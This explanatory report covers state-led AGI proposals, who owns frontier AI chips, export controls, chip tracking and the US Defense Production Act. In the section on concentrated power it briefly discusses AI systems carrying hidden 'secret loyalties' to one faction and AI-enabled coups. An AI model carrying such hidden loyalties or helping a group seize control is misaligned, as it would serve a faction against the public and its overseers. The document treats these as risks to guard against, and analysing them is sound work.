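# State-led AGI projects and the control of AI chips: pooling compute compared with export controls and chip tracking

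## What is frontier AI compute, and who holds it?

Compute is the computing capacity used to train and run AI models. It comes mostly from specialised chips, which companies install by the tens or hundreds of thousands in data centres. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, compete hardest for these chips. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Governments now treat the chips as strategic goods. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China through export controls, which forbid the sale of listed goods to listed countries or buyers, or require a licence for it. Chip tracking is a separate approach that covers any way of knowing where chips are and who holds them, from sales records to checks that the chip itself performs.

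Some people propose going further, with a state-led project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. A government, usually the US government in these proposals, would set the goal and direct the main resources, regardless of who employed the staff. Such a project would need a great many chips, and companies own most of them. The obvious way to get them is pooling, which means making several companies' chips available to one project by purchase, contract or compulsion.

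### Why governments reach for chips

Chips are easier to police than research ideas or trained models. Ideas spread through papers and conversation, and a trained model is a file that anyone with access can copy. Chips are physical goods that somebody has to make, ship, install and supply with electricity, and very few firms can do the hardest parts of that work.

The supply chain starts with chip design. Nvidia's chips made up over 66 per cent of the AI computing capacity in use at the end of 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that produces most of the public estimates in this field. Google, Amazon, AMD and the Chinese company Huawei also design chips. All of these companies except Huawei rely on one manufacturer, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), whose plants are mostly in Taiwan. TSMC depends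 on the Dutch firm ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest features onto silicon. High-bandwidth memory, the most expensive part of an AI chip, comes mostly from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, and TSMC joins it to the processor in the final package. Memory was perhaps the tightest limit on production in late 2025.

The US government can give orders to Nvidia, but ASML is Dutch and TSMC is Taiwanese. Controls on chipmaking equipment therefore work best when allies also impose them, as several do.

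Finished chips then need a data centre and power. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of a large site at $38 billion for each gigawatt that its computing equipment can draw. Servers and networks account for $26 billion of this, and the building, land and utility works for $12 billion. A single chip draws about 1,000 watts at full load. AI data centres worldwide had a capacity of tens of gigawatts by late 2025, comparable to the peak demand of New York State.

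Installations of that size are hard to hide. Researchers at Epoch AI look in satellite pictures for cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, then check local permits. They use the cooling equipment to estimate the site's power supply and number of chips. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched the figure in a permit document. Their database covered an estimated 46 per cent of the world's working AI compute on 3 December 2026, though the true share could be from 30 to 79 per cent. Smaller sites are harder to find this way, and a crate of servers is impossible to find. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had taken about 3 per cent of the world's AI compute into China by the end of 2025.

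### Measuring compute

Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well. Inference means running the trained model, for users or for research. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication or an addition. Researchers measure the size of a training run in total FLOP and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second.

Chips differ in speed, so Epoch AI converts every stock of chips into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same computing speed. The H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, and it is rated at 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, a short format now common in AI work. One of Google's version 7 TPUs performs about 2.3 times as many, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts a million of them as 2.3 million H100e. The unit reflects only rated speed, but memory and the links between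 chips also matter, especially for inference. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing speed grew 2.6-fold. Ownership figures in H100e are therefore a fair guide to who has more computing power, but are less reliable for judging what a given fleet could do.

Training Grok 4, a model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the largest run for which Epoch AI has an estimate. That is about 2.9 million chip-days at the rated speed of an H100, or 29 days for 100,000 H100s. Real training runs fall well short of the rated speed. If the chips averaged 40 per cent of it, the same 100,000 would need about 73 days. Larger runs have probably taken place since, because training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, but developers have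 disclosed little about their recent models.

The final training run also uses less of a developer's compute than one might expect. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI divided its 2025 capacity roughly evenly between inference and research and development. In 2024, most of the research share went to experiments. A government that took over a developer's chips would therefore take over the compute used to serve customers and run experiments, as well as the compute used to train the next model.

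### How much compute there is

In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated the world stock at more than 15 million H100e. By May it had raised the estimate to roughly 20 million H100e for all AI chips sold by the end of 2025 (*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, 2026). Some of those chips were not yet installed. About 16 million H100e were running at the end of the year if chips take one quarter to go from sale to operation, or about 12 million if they take two.

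Any such total goes out of date quickly. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which Epoch AI notes is slower than the roughly sixfold growth of 2023. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, shipments of Google's TPUs came to 2 million H100e, equal to a tenth of all the AI computing power sold worldwide by the end of 2025. The total stock tripled during 2025, and Epoch expected similar growth in 2026. At that pace, cumulative sales would reach between 50 and 60 million H100e by the end of 2026, but this is an extrapolation. The detailed figures on owners and users still refer to the end of 2025.

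### Owners and users

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. They are often called hyperscalers because they run the largest fleets of data centres. Google owned the most, with the equivalent of about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, a quarter of the world total, mostly in chips of its own design. By the same measure, Microsoft had just under 3.5 million, Amazon about 2.5 million, Meta about 2.3 million and Oracle just over 1 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts the combined share of Chinese companies at just over 5 per cent, excluding smuggled chips and capacity that they rent abroad.

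Governments own only a small share of frontier AI compute. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a survey of the largest installations, found that governments' and universities' share of total performance had shrunk as companies' share grew. A state that wanted to work at the frontier would therefore need more than the machines it already owned.

A list of the main users looks quite different from the list of owners. These are Epoch's estimates of what the five largest American developers were using in December 2025, for research, training and inference together:

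| Developer | Compute in use (H100e, median) | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceXAI |

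The estimate for OpenAI is one of the more reliable, because the company has disclosed its power capacity, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta are less certain, because neither Google nor Meta publishes how it divides its chips between its AI laboratory and the rest of its business.

OpenAI's share was 10 to 15 per cent of the compute then in operation. The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e, which is 38 per cent of the total if 16 million were running and about half if only 12 million were. So at least about half of the world's AI chips were used for something other than frontier AI. Google assigns about half of its machine-learning compute to its cloud business, and Meta uses a large part of its own to choose which posts and advertisements people see on Instagram. Smaller AI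 companies use some of the rest, as do models for images, biology and robotics.

This reserve may not last. In a simple illustration from Epoch, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 per cent of world compute and quadruple their holdings each year while the world total triples, so their share doubles in two and a half years. Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure was almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, compared with a reported $6.8 billion on cloud compute in all of 2025.

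OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent frontier compute because it costs so much to build. At Epoch AI's rate of $38 billion per gigawatt, OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 would cost about $72 billion to build and equip. Its reported bill for cloud computing that year was $16.3 billion. Renting lets a young company use computing capacity it could not have paid for upfront, while the cloud company raises the capital and keeps the chips if the tenant leaves. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), cloud companies supplied virtually all of the capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic used, although both developers are reportedly interested in owning more.

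The company that owns a data centre and the companies that use it can be different. Amazon owns a campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, that serves Anthropic. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta serves both OpenAI and Microsoft. Epoch AI lists the cloud company CoreWeave as the owner of the Helios site and Microsoft as the user, and Microsoft rents some of the capacity it gets from such suppliers to its own customers. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100e, from its competitor xAI. The contract for a site is often secret, so an outsider who can count the chips may still not know who is using them.

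Epoch estimates from customs records that about 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States. This is close to the hyperscalers' share, but it measures location rather than ownership. American companies also build abroad, and OpenAI is the intended user of a large site in the United Arab Emirates owned by the Emirati company G42.

### Denying, tracking and directing

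A government can deny chips to others, find out where chips are, or decide what they are used for. People often call all three "compute governance", but each places the burden on different parties. For example, Oracle owns the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, and OpenAI uses it. Epoch AI estimates the site's capacity at about 1 million H100 equivalents.

Export controls deny chips to foreign buyers, and they do not affect American data centres such as the one in Abilene. The law binds the seller, who loses a sale, while the foreign buyer goes without or looks for another source. The government has to act before delivery, and it can hold back finished chips, memory or the machines that make them. It needs to know who the buyer is, but not much about how the chips already in American data centres are used.

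Tracking places requirements on whoever holds the chips, and sometimes on the manufacturer, if the chip itself has to take part in the check. Oracle might have to report its stock, or show that the chips it declared in Texas are still there, while OpenAI's work would continue as before. Tracking does not itself stop anyone from using a chip, but it can support export controls by exposing buyers who pass chips on to forbidden destinations. It could also give a government the inventory it would want before trying to pool compute.

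Directing chips means deciding which work they do, which affects both their owner and their user. If the government claimed Abilene for a state-led project, Oracle would have to set aside its contract with OpenAI, and OpenAI would lose capacity that it uses for research and for serving customers. The government would have to direct both companies to get everything the project needs, because Oracle owns the hardware, while OpenAI has the models and the staff who know how to train them. Google and SpaceXAI are simpler cases because each group owns its chips and employs its researchers, although both also have outside tenants. A government could use the same power to forbid certain work as well as to commission it, so pooled chips could serve to slow AI development or to speed it up.

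## What have people proposed that a government do with frontier compute?

Plans for a state-led AI project differ mainly in how much control over chips the government would take. Some would leave every chip with its present owner and only give the government's orders priority. Others would set up a partnership with the companies, merge the leading developers into one project, or put the chips in public ownership. The best-known plans date from 2024 and 2025, and most are vague about hardware but give much more detail on spies, safety and who should be in command.

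| Arrangement | Who holds the chips | Who pays | What happens to the companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority in the queue | The companies that hold them now | Congress, through contracts | They stay independent, and their other customers wait |
| Public-private partnership | Mostly companies, perhaps with new secure sites | Investors for AI development, government for security and oversight | They stay private but work under supervision |
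| One pooled project | A joint venture | Congress, alongside private capital | The leading developers merge, at least for frontier work |
| Public ownership | A government, or a body that several governments own | Taxpayers | The state buys or takes them over, or they become suppliers |

### Priority in the queue

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a programme to reach AGI on the model of the Manhattan Project, the secret American effort that built the first atomic bombs. The commission is a bipartisan body that advises Congress on the security effects of trade with China, and its recommendations are not binding. It asked Congress to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to fund them. It also asked for the secretary of defense to give AI goods a DX rating, which puts an order ahead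 of all lower-rated and unrated ones.

Neither measure requires a single project, despite the name. The companies would keep their chips and their independence, and the government would be a large customer whose orders came first. The commission did not say how many chips the programme needed, whether one developer or several would get the contracts, or who would own equipment bought with public money.

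Priority of this kind helps a buyer get chips that suppliers have yet to deliver, but not those already running in someone else's data centre. This limitation matters less when the market is growing so fast. About two-thirds of the AI computing power that existed at the end of 2025 came from chips sold that year. Epoch AI estimates that the chips Google shipped of its own design in the third quarter of 2026 alone provided slightly more computing power than OpenAI was using in total in December 2025. A government with first priority for a year could therefore assemble a frontier-sized fleet without taking any installed chips. The cloud companies that had expected the new chips would lose out, as would the developers who rent from them.

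### A partnership with the companies

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) describes how a partnership might work. Harris and Harris, the two founders of the consultancy Gladstone AI, spent a year interviewing more than 100 people, including AI researchers, data-centre builders, constitutional lawyers and former special forces operators. They concluded that if one department had to oversee a national project, it would probably be the Department of Energy. The department has experience with supercomputers, secure infrastructure and nuclear non-proliferation, but little with the kind of computer used to train modern AI.

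Most of the energy, defence and security specialists Harris and Harris spoke to, including some inside the government, thought the government would do a poor job of running an AGI project day to day. Harris and Harris would therefore leave the technical work to the existing developers and limit the state to high-level supervision and to close monitoring of security, of control over the AI systems, and of the chain of command.

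Harris and Harris also doubt that Congress could pay for the whole project. When they wrote, forecasts put the largest cloud companies' infrastructure spending at $300 billion in 2025, close to 20 per cent of the federal discretionary budget. For 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend a combined total of about $740 billion, based on figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026). Harris and Harris would keep private investment coming in by letting investors earn a return on any model that the project could sell safely. The revenue could, for example, be divided according to each company's market value at the time of a merger. The government would pay for security, control research and oversight, which investors have little reason to fund.

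Harris and Harris are less clear about chips. They want a new gigawatt-scale data centre, built far from cities and designed for security from the start. They distrust existing American data centres because these depend on Chinese-made components, some of which an adversary could use for surveillance or sabotage. Yet they accept that a project starting today would have to use existing resources and companies. A single gigawatt would be too little, since OpenAI alone was using nearly twice that at the end of 2025. The project would need either several new sites, which take years to build, or the existing data centres that Harris and Harris distrust. They do not say who would own the chips in either case.

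*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a partnership that would include American allies. It would start with a pilot project alongside the companies' own work, add money in stages depending on how the pilot went, and eventually absorb the remaining frontier projects, leaving something close to a single pooled project. Training runs would take place at a small number of heavily guarded facilities.

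Cost is a large part of Belfield's case for a joint project among democracies. Belfield expected that by 2030 a frontier training run could reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 400 times the estimate for Grok 4, and need tens of millions of H100-equivalents, roughly the entire world stock at the end of 2025. If only the richest companies and states could afford such a run, Belfield argues, a joint project would be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than one owned by a technology company or a single country.

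Countries and companies would join the project to get access to scarce chips, and a separate agreement would deny advanced chips to states that refused oversight. Belfield acknowledges that there would be less reason to build a joint facility, and less leverage in controlling who could use it, if developers could train frontier models on scattered hardware or if better algorithms greatly reduced the compute they needed.

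### One pooled project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularized the idea of a single national project in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He presents it mainly as a prediction. He expects some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, after alarming demonstrations of AI's abilities and perhaps the discovery of Chinese spies in American laboratories. The leading developers would merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks), Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and electricity, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure location.

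He does not think this requires outright nationalisation. The developers might have the same relationship with the Pentagon as Boeing or Lockheed Martin, through a joint venture between the government, the AI laboratories and the big cloud companies. Once the most dangerous period had passed, the companies could go back to selling civilian products, much as Boeing used what it had learned from building air force bombers to build the 707 airliner.

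Aschenbrenner describes how much compute the project would use but says very little about how it would get the chips. He writes of using "every GPU we can find" (a GPU is the type of processor that Nvidia sells) and of a trillion-dollar cluster. At the cost per gigawatt that Epoch AI estimates, a trillion dollars would buy about 26 gigawatts, some 14 times what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. He leaves the details as "a story for another day" and does not say whether Microsoft or Amazon would sell their existing chips to the venture, lease them or contribute them as capital, or what would happen to the customers now using them.

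Belfield bases much of his case on a comparison with nuclear weapons. The comparison works fairly well for the supply of hardware but is weaker in other places. He notes that each of the sensitive items that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. By that measure, a government that can police uranium equipment could also police chips.

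The Manhattan Project comparison fits less well as a model for running a project. The Manhattan Project made a product with one buyer, so the government displaced no customers when it took charge, whereas AI developers already use much of their compute to serve paying businesses and consumers around the world. Aschenbrenner points out that private companies may make parts for nuclear weapons but may never possess a finished one, so his joint venture would give companies an unusually large role by nuclear standards. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a published reply to him, accepts his premises that AI will scale up enormously and will matter to military competition, but rejects his conclusion that the state must take over the research and the data centres. Aschenbrenner's example of Boeing supports this reply, since the air force got its bombers without owning the company.

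### Public ownership

Outright nationalisation would give the state the largest role. The government would own the chips, employ or contract the staff, and be responsible for the results. Aschenbrenner mentions the possibility but doesn't expect it, and Harris and Harris raise it as a question before settling on a partnership.

Nationalising frontier AI would involve more than taking over the labs, because other companies own most of the chips the labs use. If the US government took over OpenAI or Anthropic, it would get models and researchers but very few chips. To get the chips, it would also have to take over parts of Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, or rent from them.

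Several governments could also own a project together. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is the usual model. Its member states pay according to national income, CERN owns the accelerators, and visiting scientists from universities use them. A similar AI project would buy its own chips with public money, and companies would take part as suppliers, if at all.

Intelsat, a consortium founded in 1964 to run communications satellites, is closer to a business. National operators invested in proportion to their use of the system and voted in proportion to their investment, which initially gave the American member, Comsat, about 61 per cent of the votes. For AI, the Intelsat model would mean a jointly owned, US-led operator that held the chips and earned revenue.

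Neither precedent had to deal with equipment that is scarce and ages as quickly as AI chips do. CERN switched on its largest accelerator 14 years after approving it. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom adds that those who now have power and money have little incentive to agree to the more idealistic international schemes. He also notes that no state or international organisation is publicly known to operate a frontier AI effort today. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, goes further in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023), calling control of AI through a global regulatory authority unwise and unlikely to work.

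### Widely owned companies instead

Bostrom himself proposes leaving AGI development to one or more ordinary corporations. People all over the world could buy shares, as could foreign governments and their wealth funds, and a single country might hold up to 20 per cent. The US government would still regulate these companies and could forbid them to release a dangerous product, or halt development until they met safety standards. But it would promise not to nationalise them or impose special taxes on them. Bostrom thinks the present situation roughly matches this model, so he concludes that part of the task is to resist moves towards nationalisation.

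In one version of Bostrom's plan, the government favours a single company and could help it get ahead by restricting its competitors' access to advanced chips. That is strong state control over compute for a plan that rests on private property. Bostrom would also spread the company's data centres over several countries, as far as security allows, so that no single government could seize them all. Aschenbrenner wants the big clusters inside the United States, where the government can guard them. Spreading data centres abroad protects shareholders from the US government but makes it harder for that government to protect the models from others.

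Bostrom also claims that his scheme would be fairer than a US national project. He compares Gini coefficients, which measure inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. If all Americans, who make up 4.2 per cent of the world's population, held equal stakes in a national project and nobody else held any, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. He estimates the figure for worldwide share ownership at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. The gap is small and depends on that estimate, but the comparison does show that public ownership by one rich country would leave nearly everybody out, which supporters of a national project rarely discuss.

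### What Washington has done

The US government has not begun anything resembling these projects. In October 2026 President Donald Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force". According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), this task force coordinates federal work on AI and consults companies, consumers, religious organisations and others. Clayton, the national intelligence director, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted the next day that Trump had not said what powers it would have.

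The task force's job so far is to study and persuade. It adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. It has asked the president's science advisers to study AI risks to computer networks and infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and how well developers control their models, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). Members discussed no new laws or rules at the first meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). One working group is responsible for a voluntary accord that AI executives signed with Trump in September, and the Pentagon's member is building a system for developers to report breaches and other incidents.

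None of these tasks gives the task force authority over chips or data centres. A large expansion of its role would also meet resistance inside the administration. A 2026 Deccan Chronicle article is headlined *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'*, and *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes a Cabinet so divided over AI that part of the task force's job is to reconcile its factions.

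The most concrete result to date is a set of deadlines that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to in December 2026. They committed to hiring outside safety auditors by the end of that month and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, three of the five largest owners of AI chips, are not part of the agreement, though an arrangement to pool compute would almost certainly need to include them.

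The government can also act more like a customer than a developer of AI. In a memorandum signed in June 2026, Trump directed national security agencies to adopt AI faster and to adapt the best commercial and open-source technology for their own use, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

### Would one project be harder to steal from?

Theft is the main reason people give for wanting a single project. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, gets the result of the whole training run. Harris and Harris believe that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every frontier developer in the United States. A researcher at one developer told them about a running joke that the company was the leading Chinese AI lab, because China was probably spying on it so much. They argue that if China has penetrated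 the developers, the United States has no real lead to protect, because its advances reach China as soon as it makes them.

Much of their evidence is anonymous testimony that outsiders cannot check. There is better evidence that the defences are weak. RAND, a research organisation that works closely with the US government, has defined five levels of security for AI developers. Belfield wrote that in 2024 no company met even the third level, which should stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees. The fourth and fifth levels are for attacks by states.

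Aschenbrenner concludes that no private company could withstand the full effort of Chinese intelligence. Proper security would require intensive vetting of researchers, constant monitoring, work in sealed government facilities and armed protection of the data centres, and he thinks only a government can provide all of that.

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a self-described rough research note from the research organisation Forethought, accepts much of this argument. One project would have fewer security systems that could fail, and perhaps fewer models to guard. It would also have more money for defence than any single company and could draw on the government's expertise. The argument has some force for developers such as Anthropic that rent chips from several companies, each of which has to keep thieves out.

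However, a single national project would be a much more tempting target. Foreign intelligence services might attack it harder and sooner, before its defences were ready. It might also be so large that it had more staff and buildings to defend than the separate companies do now. At the scale Aschenbrenner imagines, it would occupy many sites.

Forethought argues that a project that is harder to steal from but a more attractive target will keep out weaker thieves, such as criminal groups and small states. It may not keep out China, which has the most skill and would have the strongest motive. Centralising may therefore do more to stop dangerous models from spreading widely than to protect an American lead over China, even though supporters usually argue for it as a way to protect that lead.

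The government could also improve security without merging the developers, by setting high standards for every frontier developer and helping each of them to meet those standards. Companies with so much revenue at stake might well pay for this. Harris and Harris want much better protection at the existing laboratories whether or not a national project goes ahead, but they argue that companies left alone will not buy enough security, because a firm that slows down to protect itself falls behind its competitors. That is a good argument for compulsory standards, but it supports a single project only if the top level of protection depends on things the government cannot provide to five companies at once, such as enough cleared staff or guarded sites. Nobody has shown this in any detail.

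### Would one project hold too much power?

The main objection to a single project is that its leaders could become too powerful for anyone to restrain. Forethought describes how this might happen. Without competitors, few people outside the project would have both the expertise to spot wrongdoing and a reason to expose it. The project would face no pressure to sell its best systems, so the rest of society might have to manage with much weaker ones. It would also be very close to the government, since a president can supervise one project far more closely than five.

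In the extreme case, a small group could use the systems to seize control of the country. Forethought is particularly concerned about secret loyalties, hidden behaviour that makes an AI system serve one person or faction. These are probably easier to install undetected when nobody else has the skill to look for them.

Five companies already own most of the world's AI compute, and Forethought acknowledges that the effect of a merger depends on how concentrated power would become anyway. But five competitors can watch each other, hire each other's unhappy staff and offer customers an alternative, and a monopoly would end all of this. Pooling the chips would also be hard to undo, because a later government that wanted to restore competition would have to redistribute the hardware for new developers to catch up.

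Aschenbrenner rejects this objection because he thinks company control would be more dangerous. If superintelligence is a weapon, leaving it to companies gives it to unelected chief executives, and he thinks one of them could plausibly overthrow the government. The US armed forces could already seize power, but a long-established system of laws, courts and officers who refuse illegal orders prevents them. The country also does not let companies hold nuclear arsenals as a check on the government's.

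This reply is serious, but a point in his own footnotes weakens it. He says the head of a company could stage a coup without the staff's cooperation, because AI would by then have replaced most of them. The same would be true of a government project. He relies on officers to refuse illegal orders, but their refusal matters only while the army still needs them, so automation would weaken that safeguard.

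Harris and Harris offer a different defence. They argue that the worst outcome is a superintelligence controlled by the Chinese Communist Party, and that an American project would at least have checks and public oversight. Even if that is true, they are comparing the United States with China, while Forethought compares one Western project with several. Their argument settles that choice only if merging the Western projects makes the United States more likely to build superintelligence first. Forethought doubts that it would, partly because China might respond by speeding up.

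Careful design could reduce the danger. Many companies could adapt the project's models and compete to sell access to them, which would spread the benefits. The law could bar the project from lobbying politicians or investing in media companies, and could require it to publish its systems' capabilities. Forethought thinks such measures would help, but they would depend on policy rather than market pressure. Companies share their products and submit to scrutiny partly because they would otherwise lose business, while a monopoly could drop its commitments once it was strong enough to ignore whoever had imposed them.

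Forethought guesses that a single project would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. It calls this view tentative, but says no one should be very confident of the opposite. It would rather work on safeguards that help whether there is one project or several.

The original Manhattan Project gives some support to their caution. Bostrom notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew it existed, and Harry Truman learned of it only after Franklin Roosevelt's death made him president. Aschenbrenner cites the same history and suggests that the Senate should confirm the key officials of any AI project. This would give Congress a say in who runs the project but no information about how its chips are used. The secrecy that protects the models from spies would make that information harder to get.

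## Could the US government lawfully redirect private chips?

The US government can probably claim new AI chips ahead of other buyers, but its power to take over chips that companies have already installed is much more doubtful. Both powers depend mainly on the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in 1950, early in the Korean War, to let the president direct industry towards military needs. To buy chips from a willing seller, the government needs little more than money from Congress. It needs the DPA when the seller has promised the chips to another buyer or does not want to sell.

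The original Act had seven parts, called titles. Congress renewed only three in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending. Title I lets the president give defence orders priority and allocate scarce goods, Title III pays companies to expand supply, and Title VII covers information gathering and voluntary agreements. Title II, which granted the power to requisition property, was among those Congress let expire.

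### Is the Act in force?

The Act is in force in early December 2026, but most of it expires on 11 December unless Congress renews it again. Section 2004 of a government funding bill, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), extended it from the previous expiry date of 30 September. The president signed the bill on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026).

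Congress has renewed the Act at least 53 times, sometimes late. It lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025. During a lapse, agencies cannot issue new rated contracts, but they can arguably still place rated orders under some existing contracts, as the law firm Haynes Boone explains in *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) notes that a few sections never expire, including the one that protects companies from being sued for obeying an order.

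A bill before the House would renew the Act until 2031 but narrow Title I. The president could use the priority power only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April, but by mid-August no senator had introduced a companion bill. The new condition might not hinder a state-led AI project much, because the president can declare a national emergency without asking Congress first.

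### Title I: priority and allocation

Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the president require a company to accept a defence contract and perform it before any other. The Pentagon does this regularly, including for software and IT services, according to the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, 2026).

Each such order is rated either DO or DX. Most are DO. DX, the higher rating, is for a short list of programmes that the secretary of defense or the deputy secretary considers most urgent. A supplier must fill DO orders before unrated ones, and DX orders before both. If two orders with the same rating conflict, the one with the earlier delivery date goes first. The DX rating that the US-China commission wanted for AI would therefore have put AI ahead of most other military purchases as well as civilian ones.

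Ratings also pass down the supply chain. A company that needs parts for a rated order must place rated orders with its own suppliers, who must do the same. These obligations apply only where US law does. Nvidia would have to put the government ahead of its other customers, but it could not use the rating to force TSMC's plants in Taiwan or memory makers in South Korea to produce more.

Title I also lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever terms seem necessary for national defence. The government used this power to ration metals during the Korean War. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces whom Rozenshtein cites, says the government has hardly used it since. During the coronavirus pandemic, the Trump and Biden administrations relied on these broader powers to redirect medical supplies, vaccines and test kits. The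 courts have had few chances to rule on how far the allocation power extends.

Before the president can control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the Act requires him to find that the material is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government could not otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting civilian supply. The Congressional Research Service describes these findings as a requirement for any use of Title I, but the statute's wording is narrower, and agencies place ordinary rated orders without them. A plan to divide the whole supply of AI chips between a national project and everyone else would need these findings.

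### Title III: buying chips with public money

Title III of the Defense Production Act lets the government make or guarantee loans, and buy goods or commit to buying them, to build up industries that defence depends on. Dodge (2024), in *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act*, a paper from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, argues that the president could use it to buy GPUs for a publicly owned cloud. The proposed cloud was meant to give researchers and public bodies an alternative to a few dominant companies, but the same legal argument would also support a state-led AGI project.

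Dodge argues that GPUs probably count as an "industrial resource" or a "critical technology item", the two kinds of goods that Title III covers. In 2003, Congress extended the Act's definition of national defence to include protecting critical infrastructure, which it defined to include computer systems. President Reagan set a precedent in the 1980s by using the Act to support research into machine intelligence and microelectronics. The government would buy the chips under Title III and use Title I to get them before other buyers.

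The president would first have to find that the chips were essential to defence, that industry would not supply enough of them without help, and that a purchase under Title III was the best remedy. The second finding would have been easier to defend during the GPU shortage of 2023 than now, when suppliers deliver many more chips. However, the president can waive the findings by declaring that a shortfall would severely damage national defence, and Dodge notes that presidents often use this waiver.

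Money is a bigger obstacle than the legal tests. Title III purchases above $50 million need an act of Congress unless the president waives that requirement too. At $30,000 per H100, the top price Dodge gives, $50 million buys about 1,700 chips. The fund that pays for such purchases may carry over no more than $750 million from earlier years, enough for 25,000 chips. OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s in December 2025.

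Congress could provide far more, because the cap does not apply to money appropriated for the current year. The Defense Department requested about $30.4 billion for DPA programmes in the 2027 budget, according to the Congressional Research Service. That would buy roughly a million H100s, not counting buildings or electricity. However, the department wants much of the money for chemicals, minerals and munitions.

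### Energy orders in 2026

The Trump administration has used Title III for energy. In April 2026 Trump issued several determinations, including one that gas pipelines, gas storage and liquefied natural gas capacity were essential to national defence. Budget records on OpenOMB's *Defense Production Act* page show that the White House then moved $500 million of DPA money to the Energy Department and later raised the sum to $910 million. The money came from a 2025 law in which Congress provided $1 billion for the Act.

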